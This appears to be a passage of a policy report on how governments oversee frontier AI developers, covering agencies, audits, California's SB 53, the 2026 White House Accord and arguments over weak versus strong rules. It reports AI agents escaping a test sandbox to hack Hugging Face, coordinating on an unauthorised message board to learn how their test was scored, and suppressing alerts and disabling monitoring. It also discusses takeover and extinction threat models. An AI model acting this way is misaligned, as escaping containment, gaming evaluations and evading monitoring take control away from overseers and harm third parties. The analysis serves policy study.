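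Even a well-designed check before release would miss some dangers. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them an unreleased prototype, had escaped from a test environment and hacked into the website Hugging Face. The US framework gives officials access shortly before a developer shares a model with partners, which may be months after the developer starts using it. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put models on the European market, so a model that a company uses only internally may fall outside it. Overseeing such models would require inspectors who work inside the companies all year, as examiners do at the largest banks.

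### A larger agency and who would pay for it

The most direct way to make up the shortfall is to create a new agency, as Australia plans to do. A new agency can hire people for this task alone, and legislators can give it powers suited to the technology. But it would start without the kind of record that made drug companies take the FDA seriously, and would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists as everyone else.

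Expanding an existing body would be quicker. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year to run basic evaluations and develop simple standards. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to make the centre permanent, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million (FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). NIST's budget slides list an extra $17 million for AI in fiscal year 2027. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI has also called for a stronger CAISI, in a proposal that would turn several state laws into federal law and then override the states.

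Giving CAISI enforcement powers could make it less useful as a partner, because developers may tell a research body things they would hide from a regulator that can punish them. One solution is to keep the testers separate from the enforcers, much as the NTSB is separate from the FAA. The testers would still need a legal right to access models, or companies could withhold the ones that worried them most.

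A larger budget will not help an agency much if it cannot offer competitive pay. The normal US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, and leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. Some people will accept less to do public work, and Congress can relax the limit. It already lets the SEC and the Federal Reserve set their own pay scales, although both still pay much less than Wall Street.

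Stein and colleagues suggest funding oversight partly through fees on the industry. Obernolte's $100 million would be 0.4% of the $25 billion they used for the industry's 2024 revenue, and a smaller share if the industry has grown. Fees also make an agency less dependent on annual budgets. But companies want something in return, as drug companies did when they gained a say in the FDA's deadlines. A legislature can reduce this problem by fixing the fee in law and giving companies no say in the agency's targets. An agency is also more exposed to industry pressure if companies can choose their regulator, because it loses income when a company leaves.

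### Licensed private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different approach in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the level of safety AI companies must achieve, and license private regulators to work out how to reach it. Every company would have to hire one. The private regulators could pay market salaries and would compete to invent better and cheaper ways of checking models. The government would monitor their results and could withdraw a licence.

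The main objection to private regulators is that companies would choose the most lenient one, as Gujarat's factories chose lenient auditors. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing a licence to keep regulators from being lenient. Suppose a private regulator earns $200 million a year, including $40 million from a developer that will leave if its model fails a test. Counting only one year's revenue, the regulator profits from passing a dangerous model unless its chance of losing the licence is above 20%. The government would therefore need its own experts to catch at least one such decision in five.

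A government would also need a way to measure how well private regulators perform. It can count injuries or pollution and punish a regulator whose clients do badly. But if the harm is a catastrophe that has never happened, every regulator will have a perfect record until the first one occurs. The government would have to judge their methods instead, and so do much of the work it had hoped to hand over.

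Dean Ball, who later helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, proposed a voluntary version in 2025. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that chose to take part, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The plan would give companies a reason to accept scrutiny even if Congress does not require it, and would replace unpredictable court rulings with standards that experts can update.

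Under this bargain, the public would give up little where the very largest harms are concerned, because no company could pay the damages anyway. It would give up more where a company could pay, as with a cyberattack costing $5 billion. Protection from lawsuits would then remove an incentive to take care, and the public would depend on the certifier's judgement. The SEC made a similar bargain with the largest investment banks in 2004, and it turned out badly.

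Stein and colleagues propose dividing the work between public and private auditors. Government staff, or specialists appointed by the government, would run tests that require secret information or access to a model's inner workings. Private firms would run standard tests and check companies' management and security. The government could assign these firms to developers, as in Gujarat's reformed audits.

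This would require fewer government staff, but officials would still have to check the auditors, just as a small SEC office checks private credit-rating agencies. Congress created that office after the agencies gave top ratings to many of the mortgage investments that collapsed in the 2008 crisis.

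## What have weak instruments achieved with AI companies so far?

Governments have mostly used weak instruments with frontier AI developers, apart from the EU's new powers and the US export order against Anthropic. The companies have made public promises, published information about their own risks and let a few outsiders review their work. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, four months after the company's agents hacked Hugging Face.

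### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined the next year. They promised to test new models for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking, share information about risks, and guard their models' parameters. They also promised to reward outsiders who find flaws, label AI-generated images and sound, publish reports on each model, and conduct research. The White House created no way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

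In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company earned a point for each question if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 to show it had done what the question described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

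The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged about 40%.

| Does the company show that it... | Companies that earned the point, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| reports what its models can do? | 16 |
| reports what people should not use them for? | 15 |
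| shares information about risks with other companies? | 9 |
| shares non-public information with the government? | 2 |
| tests for every kind of danger on the White House's list? | 2 |
| gives its trust and safety team enough resources or authority? | 2 |
| has a programme to detect threats from its own staff? | 1 |

Every company described its models' abilities, which also helps to advertise them. Far fewer showed that they had taken steps that cost money or let outsiders look more closely. Companies scored lowest on protecting parameter files, with an average of 17% and 11 scores of zero. Some of those 11 companies hardly develop models of their own, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security methods secret. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three security points, so a company can evidently publish something useful about its security.

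These scores measure what companies published, so a company may have scored zero despite keeping its promise privately, or earned a point despite doing little. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The study also had no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of companies that had made no commitments, so it cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. The best studies of Responsible Care could at least compare members' plants with similar plants outside the programme.

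OpenAI had the highest score, but its agents later hacked another company, so a high score did not mean that a company had its models under control. One of the five points OpenAI missed was for empowering its trust and safety team. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). This is only one case, but it suggests that an average over 30 questions can hide the few that matter most.

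### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection that each company should set up. It should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee make sure that the company fixes any problems.

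The Accord had no dates at first. The companies agreed to some in early December, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
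| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is complying |

These promises are easier to check than the ones from 2023, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. The quality of the audits will be much harder to judge. The companies hire their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did under the system that produced false reports, and the auditors have no deadline. Each company also writes the internal standards for its controls, so it could pass an audit by keeping those standards low.

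The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Microsoft and Amazon, which both made the 2023 commitments and scored above average on them, are not among the six signatories.

The people involved disagree about what should follow the Accord. It mentions that laws may eventually make sense, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Basu contrasts this with the view of David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, who treated the signing as a success in itself. If voters share Sacks's view, the Accord could reduce support for a law, as voluntary promises did in experiments by Malhotra and his co-authors.

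The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, after a meeting hosted by President Macron of France. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, but Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both the Accord and the Paris Call.

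Its most concrete promise is that developers will have ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This matters because officials who see a model only shortly before release cannot protect anyone during the months when the developer is already using it.

The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that changed nothing could argue that it had complied. The signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this adds little in a country that has no such standards. They agreed to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation on incidents would help.

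Stanciuc reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it is too weak. The declaration may still be useful if governments and companies agree on a common way to classify incidents, since the events of 2026 showed how much the count depends on what is defined as an incident.

### California's disclosure law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, was the first US law aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier AI. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, and some of its duties apply only to those with revenues above $500 million a year.

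| Duty | Who has it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Large developers | Explain how the company tests for catastrophic risks, what it will do if it finds them, and how it protects its models from theft. Follow the framework and review it every year. |
| Publish a report on each new model | All frontier developers | Describe the model and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and any role that outside evaluators had. |
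| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. |
| Assess risks from internal use | Large developers | Send the emergency office regular summaries, normally every three months. |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | Do not punish safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for concerns. |

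The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. That is very little for a company like OpenAI, which was reportedly raising money in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. SB 53 therefore depends mostly on companies' fear of bad publicity, lawsuits and stricter laws.

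New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, but its law is not yet in force, so it has no track record.

### Trust but verify

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Legislators may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, or act too late if they wait for evidence. SB 53 therefore lets companies decide how to manage their risks, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose what they do so that officials can check it. The resulting evidence should help legislators write better laws. The think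 tank AEI also thinks mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

So far California has trusted AI companies more than it has checked on them. SB 53 gives officials no right to test a model or to station inspectors inside a company, although the attorney general can demand documents in an investigation. Ziosi and her co-authors call the law a "critical first step" and want the state to develop better ways of evaluating models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want it to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research, which could make capabilities grow very quickly.

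Several of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law, including one author now at the emergency office that receives incident reports and another at Anthropic. Their praise for the law therefore deserves some caution, though their list of its gaps is consistent with what happened in 2026.

### The first year of SB 53

The large developers published safety frameworks, but this is weak evidence that SB 53 worked, because the leading ones were already doing so. Sixteen companies had promised at a May 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. The law added a possible penalty for a company that does not follow its own framework.

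An early dispute showed how hard that is to enforce. In February 2026 Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. The framework called for safeguards against misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intends, in models with a high level of hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that it had complied with the law.

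A company that writes its own rules can leave itself room to interpret them. If the state punishes companies for breaking specific promises, it also gives them a reason to make vaguer ones. California could reduce this problem by deciding how detailed a framework must be. Ziosi and her co-authors list this decision among the choices that will shape how the law works.

Outsiders can't yet judge how well incident reporting works, or tell how many reports the emergency office has received, if any, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary that leaves out companies' names, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from whistleblowers.

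### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

Supporters of disclosure laws and voluntary reporting argue that even weak rules reveal warning signs before a disaster. The incidents of 2026 were a hard test of this claim.

The most serious incident OpenAI has disclosed began during a test of its models' hacking ability. In July, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from the internet escaped and attacked Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. The intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days and reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

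After announcing the attack, OpenAI looked for earlier cases and published them in batches, including six in mid-September, when it also introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By 16 October it had published 19 cases, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most had happened in May or June, months before the public heard about them.

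| How the information came out | What people learned |
|---|---|
| Companies chose to publish it | OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and its other published cases; four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered other organisations' systems; a similar case at Meta |
| California investigated | More than 80 incidents that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators, according to the state |
| Journalists and their sources revealed it | Safety warnings that OpenAI executives had brushed aside; a much larger number of episodes that companies were still examining |
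| SB 53 required a report | Nothing public yet |

Nearly all the detailed public information therefore came from companies that chose to publish it, which is an achievement for voluntary reporting. In response to this information, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, Australia decided to create a regulator, and companies promised in the White House Accord to try to stop their models from hacking other systems. These responses support the argument that evidence about small failures can lead to action before a large one.

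But companies disclosed only part of what they knew. In its lawsuit, California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. If both numbers are right, the public heard about at most a third of the incidents, though the two counts may use different definitions.

The largest reported count of AI incidents depends even more on what counts as an incident. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents, many of them not public. Some happened in tests that try to make models misbehave, and most had caused no known harm outside the companies. A company that runs 500,000 such tests would record 10,000 incidents if its models misbehaved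 in 2% of them. A regulator that received a report of every incident would struggle to find the few that mattered.

SB 53 has the opposite problem, because its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Losing control of a model or having its parameter file stolen counts only if somebody is killed or injured. A third category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of known damage, so it would probably count only under the remaining category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must also happen outside a test meant to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the attack met those conditions. A near miss of the kind that aviation's reporting system collects may therefore never reach California's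 officials.

Australia's government did not learn of the June breach of its Medicare data portal until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, November 2026). SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell Australia, because incident reports under the law go to California. The law's 15-day limit also runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly can discover a breach late and still report it on time.

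It is hard to know whether SB 53 encouraged the voluntary disclosures. Its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may have made OpenAI's lawyers more careful about what the company left out. But Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, was conducting its own investigation, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret for long. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents that summer. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) described Meta as the third major developer to report that a model had breached another company's systems during testing. Each disclosure probably made the next one less embarrassing, and a company that stayed silent risked having someone else reveal its incidents.

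### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, subpoenaed the company on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. He used two older parts of state law, which forbid unfair or deceptive business practices and public nuisances. The suit alleges that OpenAI developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", as Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

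*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI developer has found. The company also pointed to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

The state wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation it proves, so the penalties would total $100 million if it proved 20,000 violations by each. California courts have sometimes counted every misled customer as a separate violation, so the total could be large for a company with so many users. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and to order changes to its practices. Those orders could restrict the company much more than SB 53 does,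 since that law mainly requires it to publish and follow its own plans.

The case also gives companies' voluntary promises a legal force they originally lacked. If OpenAI told customers that it developed models safely while knowing that it did not, the state can treat the promise as deception. Companies might respond by keeping their promises or by making fewer of them. SB 53 limits the second response by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework.

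Disclosure carries a similar risk. Part of the state's case rests on information that OpenAI published itself. In October it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and it later published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If honest reports mainly lead to lawsuits, other developers may publish less. Unlike aviation's reporting system, SB 53 does not protect developers that disclose more than the law requires.

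### METR's review of Anthropic

A company can also let outsiders check its claims. In October 2026 METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which examined Anthropic's argument that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR also examined some evidence that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report.

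METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to give its models good aims. That reason is much less reassuring because each new model is more capable than the last, so a conclusion that was correct in July could be out of date a few months later even if Anthropic's safeguards stayed as good.

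METR could not establish that the models were free of dangerous aims. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. More time or access might have helped, but would not have given METR a reliable test for misalignment.

The public still learned something from the review that was not in Anthropic's own report. The withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could see them only because Anthropic agreed to show them. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe the role of outside evaluators in assessing a new model, but it does not require the developer to use any.

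## When harm could be catastrophic, is a weak instrument better than none?

People who expect AI to cause only ordinary accidents can accept a weak law such as California's SB 53 and improve it later. Those who think AI could kill most of humanity disagree about whether to support weak laws, ignore them or fight them.

### Weak rules alongside a campaign for strong ones

Michael Dickens, who writes about the risk of human extinction from AI, wants an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until developers can prove it safe. But in June 2026 he argued that weak rules are good, although strong ones are much better. He expects weak rules to do only a little to prevent a disaster directly. For example, a compulsory test might catch a fatal flaw, and limits on chip exports might slow foreign competitors and reduce the pressure to rush.

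Dickens puts more weight on what weak rules make possible later. A government cannot enforce a ban unless it knows who can build advanced AI, so it must eventually monitor developers or their chips. Published test results and whistleblower protections also make the public more likely to hear about a frightening incident while there is still time to act. He is less confident that a weak law makes politicians more willing to pass a strong one, because the evidence is mixed.

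Dickens's main argument against weak rules is that campaigning for them takes time that people could spend campaigning for strong ones. The time lost varies a great deal. SB 53 was not competing with a stronger bill, so an organisation that wanted a ban could endorse it with a short statement. A year of lobbying for a disclosure law would be much harder to justify. He also doubts that every weak rule would help. If companies must announce large training runs but officials have no power to restrict them, he can't see what the announcement achieves.

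Other campaigners support a weak law only if it does not displace a stronger one. In September 2026 a coalition of consumer groups, AI safety organisations and others wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits. The coalition also asked Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

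Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October. According to the company's description, quoted in New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), the bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish what they find, accept independent evaluation and maintain strong security. Such a law would probably be better than having no rules.

But the United States already had some rules, and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court. The draft required the court to consider the harm that blocking the model might do, but did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the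 model in use. The draft would also have overridden state laws such as SB 53.

Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on security and on AI systems that automate AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. The original draft is still an example of a law that looks better than nothing but may be worse than the rules it would replace. Those rules include the informal government approvals that the Center for American Progress has described.

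### Only an enforced international halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, thinks that only a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence would be enough. It argues that nobody knows how to give such a system reliable aims, so the first one would probably kill everyone, whichever company or country built it. Disclosure rules, audits and fines can make a developer more careful, but it will still fail if it does not know how to solve the problem. A ban in one country would move the work to another.

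In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft treaty to enforce such a halt. It would forbid training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require countries to monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

MIRI does not reject every lesser step by governments. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that depends on how and how soon they get involved. Yudkowsky and Soares found that policymakers often assume the companies have AI under control, while people in the industry assume that regulation will fix the problem. They cite Google's chief executive, who called the underlying risk high but expected humanity to rally as the risk grew. A weak law could make this worse if it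 convinces each side that the other is dealing with the danger.

Many AI researchers dispute the first step of the argument. They expect developers to learn how to control powerful systems by working on weaker ones and correcting their mistakes. MIRI replies that methods that work on a weak system may fail on one that can outwit its makers, and that nobody would get a second attempt.

Even people who accept all of MIRI's premises have a reason to want some weak rules. Inspectors could not enforce the draft treaty without registers of chips, trained staff and ways to check what a data centre is doing. Ordinary regulation can start to put these in place. Without them, an international ban can itself be a weak instrument, as the Biological Weapons Convention was.

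### Keeping governments out

Some critics in online debates about AI risk accept that AI could be catastrophic but expect governments to make the danger worse. Politicians answer to voters in one country and face an election within a few years, while most victims of a global catastrophe would be foreigners or people not yet born. Governments also want powerful AI for their armed forces. The critics compare AI with nuclear technology, where governments restricted civilian power stations while building thousands of warheads.

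They add that opponents can turn a safety law against its purpose. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study how major projects would affect the environment, and it now delays clean energy projects as well as polluting ones. A law on AI might likewise require procedures that don't make models safer, or it might reward models for giving socially acceptable answers instead of honest ones.

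But AI companies have many of the same faults. Like governments, they would suffer only a small part of the harm from a global catastrophe, and they compete with each other as countries do. Critics would therefore need to show both that governments are short-sighted and that adding a government's faults to the companies' faults makes a catastrophe more likely. Their argument works best against rules that concentrate AI in military hands, and poorly against protection for whistleblowers.

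Strict rules could also lead to deaths by delaying medical advances. One participant in these debates noted that about 0.7% of people die each year. If advanced AI would quickly end disease and ageing, a one-year pause would have to reduce the risk of everyone dying by more than 0.7 percentage points to save lives overall. The real threshold is probably much lower, because AI is unlikely to prevent every death as soon as it arrives. The calculation also leaves out everyone who would never be born if humanity died out. This concern applies much less to weak rules, which hardly delay anything.

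The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and the economist James Broughel object that proposals for strict control rest on speculative harms. Regulators usually compare a rule's costs with the harm it should prevent, using records of past accidents. For a catastrophe without precedent, they have to guess at the harm, while the costs to companies and customers are real. The objection was stronger before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which proved that developers can lose control of their models. But the attack falls far short of showing that a model could kill millions of people.

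### Gathering evidence first

Supporters of disclosure laws, such as the American Enterprise Institute, propose a compromise in which governments collect information and train staff now, then write strict rules once they know which ones work.

The plan depends on someone producing the evidence before the catastrophe, and companies have little reason to look for dangers that could stop them from selling a product. In 2025 the computer scientist Stephen Casper and two colleagues argued that demands for more evidence can become a way to delay regulation, as they did with tobacco. They proposed that the first rules should require companies to produce and share evidence. A government could also decide in advance what it will do if a test finds a particular danger, to avoid a new political argument when the result comes in.

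### Would a few AI companies be easy to oversee?

All of these positions, except that of the last critics, assume something about whether officials could enforce a strong rule. In a 2022 exchange on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, one participant said that overseeing AI would probably be much easier than regulating finance, as the SEC does. If building human-level AI cost more than $1 billion, fewer than 20 companies in the Western world might be able to try. Those companies would also watch each other, because a competitor that broke the rules would gain an unfair advantage.

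Another participant asked what a ban would prohibit. A law against AI that murders people would add little to the laws against murder, and would not stop a developer who wrongly believed that a program was safe. If developers had to submit their programs for approval, the government would need staff who could recognise the dangerous ones. If the government relied on lawyers to look for violations, it would mostly stop people from breaking the law in public. For example, the participant said that US regulators knew to warn George Hotz, who was developing a driverless-car device, only because he had posted videos of it.

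The first participant has so far been right that only a few companies can afford to build the most capable models. But having few firms to supervise does not make supervision easy. The SEC had only five investment banks in its voluntary programme, and its staff still failed to act on what they knew about Bear Stearns. A bank's capital is also much easier to measure than the aims of an AI model.

The first participant suggested that people worried about AI could take jobs at the new agency. The UK's AI Security Institute has since hired some experts from leading companies, but the small size of the EU's evaluation unit suggests that hiring enough of them is harder.

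The two participants came closest to agreement on how to word a rule. Both thought a limit on computing power, which officials can measure, had a better chance of working than one based on a concept such as "general intelligence". But such a limit works only while dangerous models are expensive to train. The first participant accepted that regulation would probably not help much if as many groups could build such models as can run a hedge fund.

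Suppose the computation needed to reach a given ability halves every year. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $100 million in a little over three years, and a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations that covers it today would no longer cover it. The government could lower the limit, but it would have many more developers to watch, some of them in countries without such a law. A strong rule based on computing power may therefore give only a few years of protection, which is a reason to pass it early and use the time to find another method.

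A participant in the exchange also warned about loosely defined bans. In 2014 the US government paused federal funding for some gain-of-function research, which can involve making viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and lifted the pause three years later. The participant feared that AI developers would respond to a ban by describing the same work as developing harmless tools.

### A formula for a weak rule's value

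The disagreement is easier to follow if the effects of a weak rule are written as a sum:

V = B − C + (Δ × S) − F.

V is the rule's net value, and B is the value of the risk it removes directly. C is the rule's cost, including the time people spend campaigning for it. Δ is the change the rule causes in the chance of getting a strong rule, which may be positive or negative, and S is what the strong rule would be worth. F is the harm from false reassurance, for example if a hospital trusts an unsafe model because it passed a worthless audit. Any effect of reassurance on voters belongs in Δ and is left out of F to avoid counting it twice.

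Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance of a catastrophe that would cost $50 trillion, an expected loss of $1 trillion. A weak rule that cuts the risk by one-fiftieth, from 2% to 1.96%, is worth $20 billion. A strong rule that halves the risk is worth $500 billion. If the weak rule costs $1 billion and causes no false reassurance, its net value is $19 billion before counting its effect on the chance that the strong rule is adopted. Each percentage point reduction in that chance costs $5 billion, so the weak rule does net harm if it lowers the chance by more than 3.8 percentage points.

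| Change to the example | Largest fall in the strong rule's chance before the weak rule does net harm |
|---|---|
| None | 3.8 percentage points |
| The catastrophe would cost $500 trillion | 4.0 |
| False reassurance does $10 billion of harm | 1.8 |
| The weak rule cuts the risk by one-tenth | 19.8 |
| The strong rule costs $100 billion | 4.8 |
| The strong rule would replace the weak one, and had a 20% chance of passing | 3.1 |

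When the stakes are this high, whether a weak rule is worth the political risk depends mostly on how much of the catastrophic risk each rule removes. Making the catastrophe ten times worse hardly changes the answer, because it raises the value of both rules. People who disagree completely about how likely a catastrophe is can therefore still agree about the weak rule. Someone who shares MIRI's view would consider the weak rule's direct benefit close to zero and judge the rule almost entirely by whether it makes a halt more or less likely.

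The range in the last column is also smaller than anyone can measure. Historians cannot tell whether past weak laws helped or delayed strong ones, let alone whether they changed the chance of a strong law by three percentage points or five. If a weak rule raised the chance of a strong one by four points, its indirect benefit would be as large as its direct one.

The formula also applies to Dickens's point about effort. Suppose a group could use a year's work to raise either the weak rule's chance of passing by 20 percentage points or the strong rule's by one. The first is worth $3.8 billion and the second $5 billion, so the group should work on the strong rule. It should still welcome the weak rule if somebody else gets it passed, as long as this does not reduce the strong rule's chance by too much.

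The example also assumes that the strong rule can be enforced, but an agency without enough experts might remove far less than half of the risk. If it removed only a tenth, the strong rule would be worth $100 billion, and the weak rule could lower the strong rule's chance of adoption by 19 percentage points before doing net harm. The example ignores timing too. If the risk is spread evenly over ten years, an 18-month delay costs the strong rule 15% of its value, or $75 billion, nearly four times the direct value of the weak rule. A weak rule that can start immediately is therefore useful while the strong one is being prepared, but it does more harm than good if it delays the strong one by 18 months.

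### Small probabilities and precaution

People who think the harm is speculative can also use the formula. Leaving aside any effect on later rules, the weak rule in the example is worth its $1 billion cost if the chance of the $50 trillion catastrophe is more than 1 in 1,000. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 100,000 should oppose it, at least on these grounds.

Extinction makes the calculation much less stable. If each life is valued at $10 million, a little less than US agencies typically use, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion. The same rule, cutting the risk by the same fraction, would be worthwhile if the chance of extinction were more than about 1 in 1.6 million. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a chance of 1 in a million from 1 in 10 million, so whether the rule seemed worthwhile would depend on little more than a guess.

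Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward later. However unlikely you think he is to pay, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile. Whoever described the largest disaster could lead a legislature in the same way if it simply multiplied probabilities by losses.

One response is to ignore very small chances, such as anything below 1 in a million, but such chances can add up. If 10,000 developers each created a separate 1 in 2 million risk of catastrophe, the legislature would ignore every one, although the combined risk would be about 0.5%. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that any theory of how to weigh such chances must sometimes give up a sure benefit for a tiny chance of a huge one, refuse a vastly larger prize because it is very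 slightly less likely, or rank options inconsistently.

These puzzles matter less if the risk is a few per cent, as many AI researchers have estimated in surveys. Governments already regulate many risks smaller than 2%, and the main doubt is whether the estimates are reliable.

The precautionary principle is an alternative when nobody can estimate the probabilities. The version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, says governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This answers the objection that the harm is speculative, but officials must still judge which measures are cost-effective.

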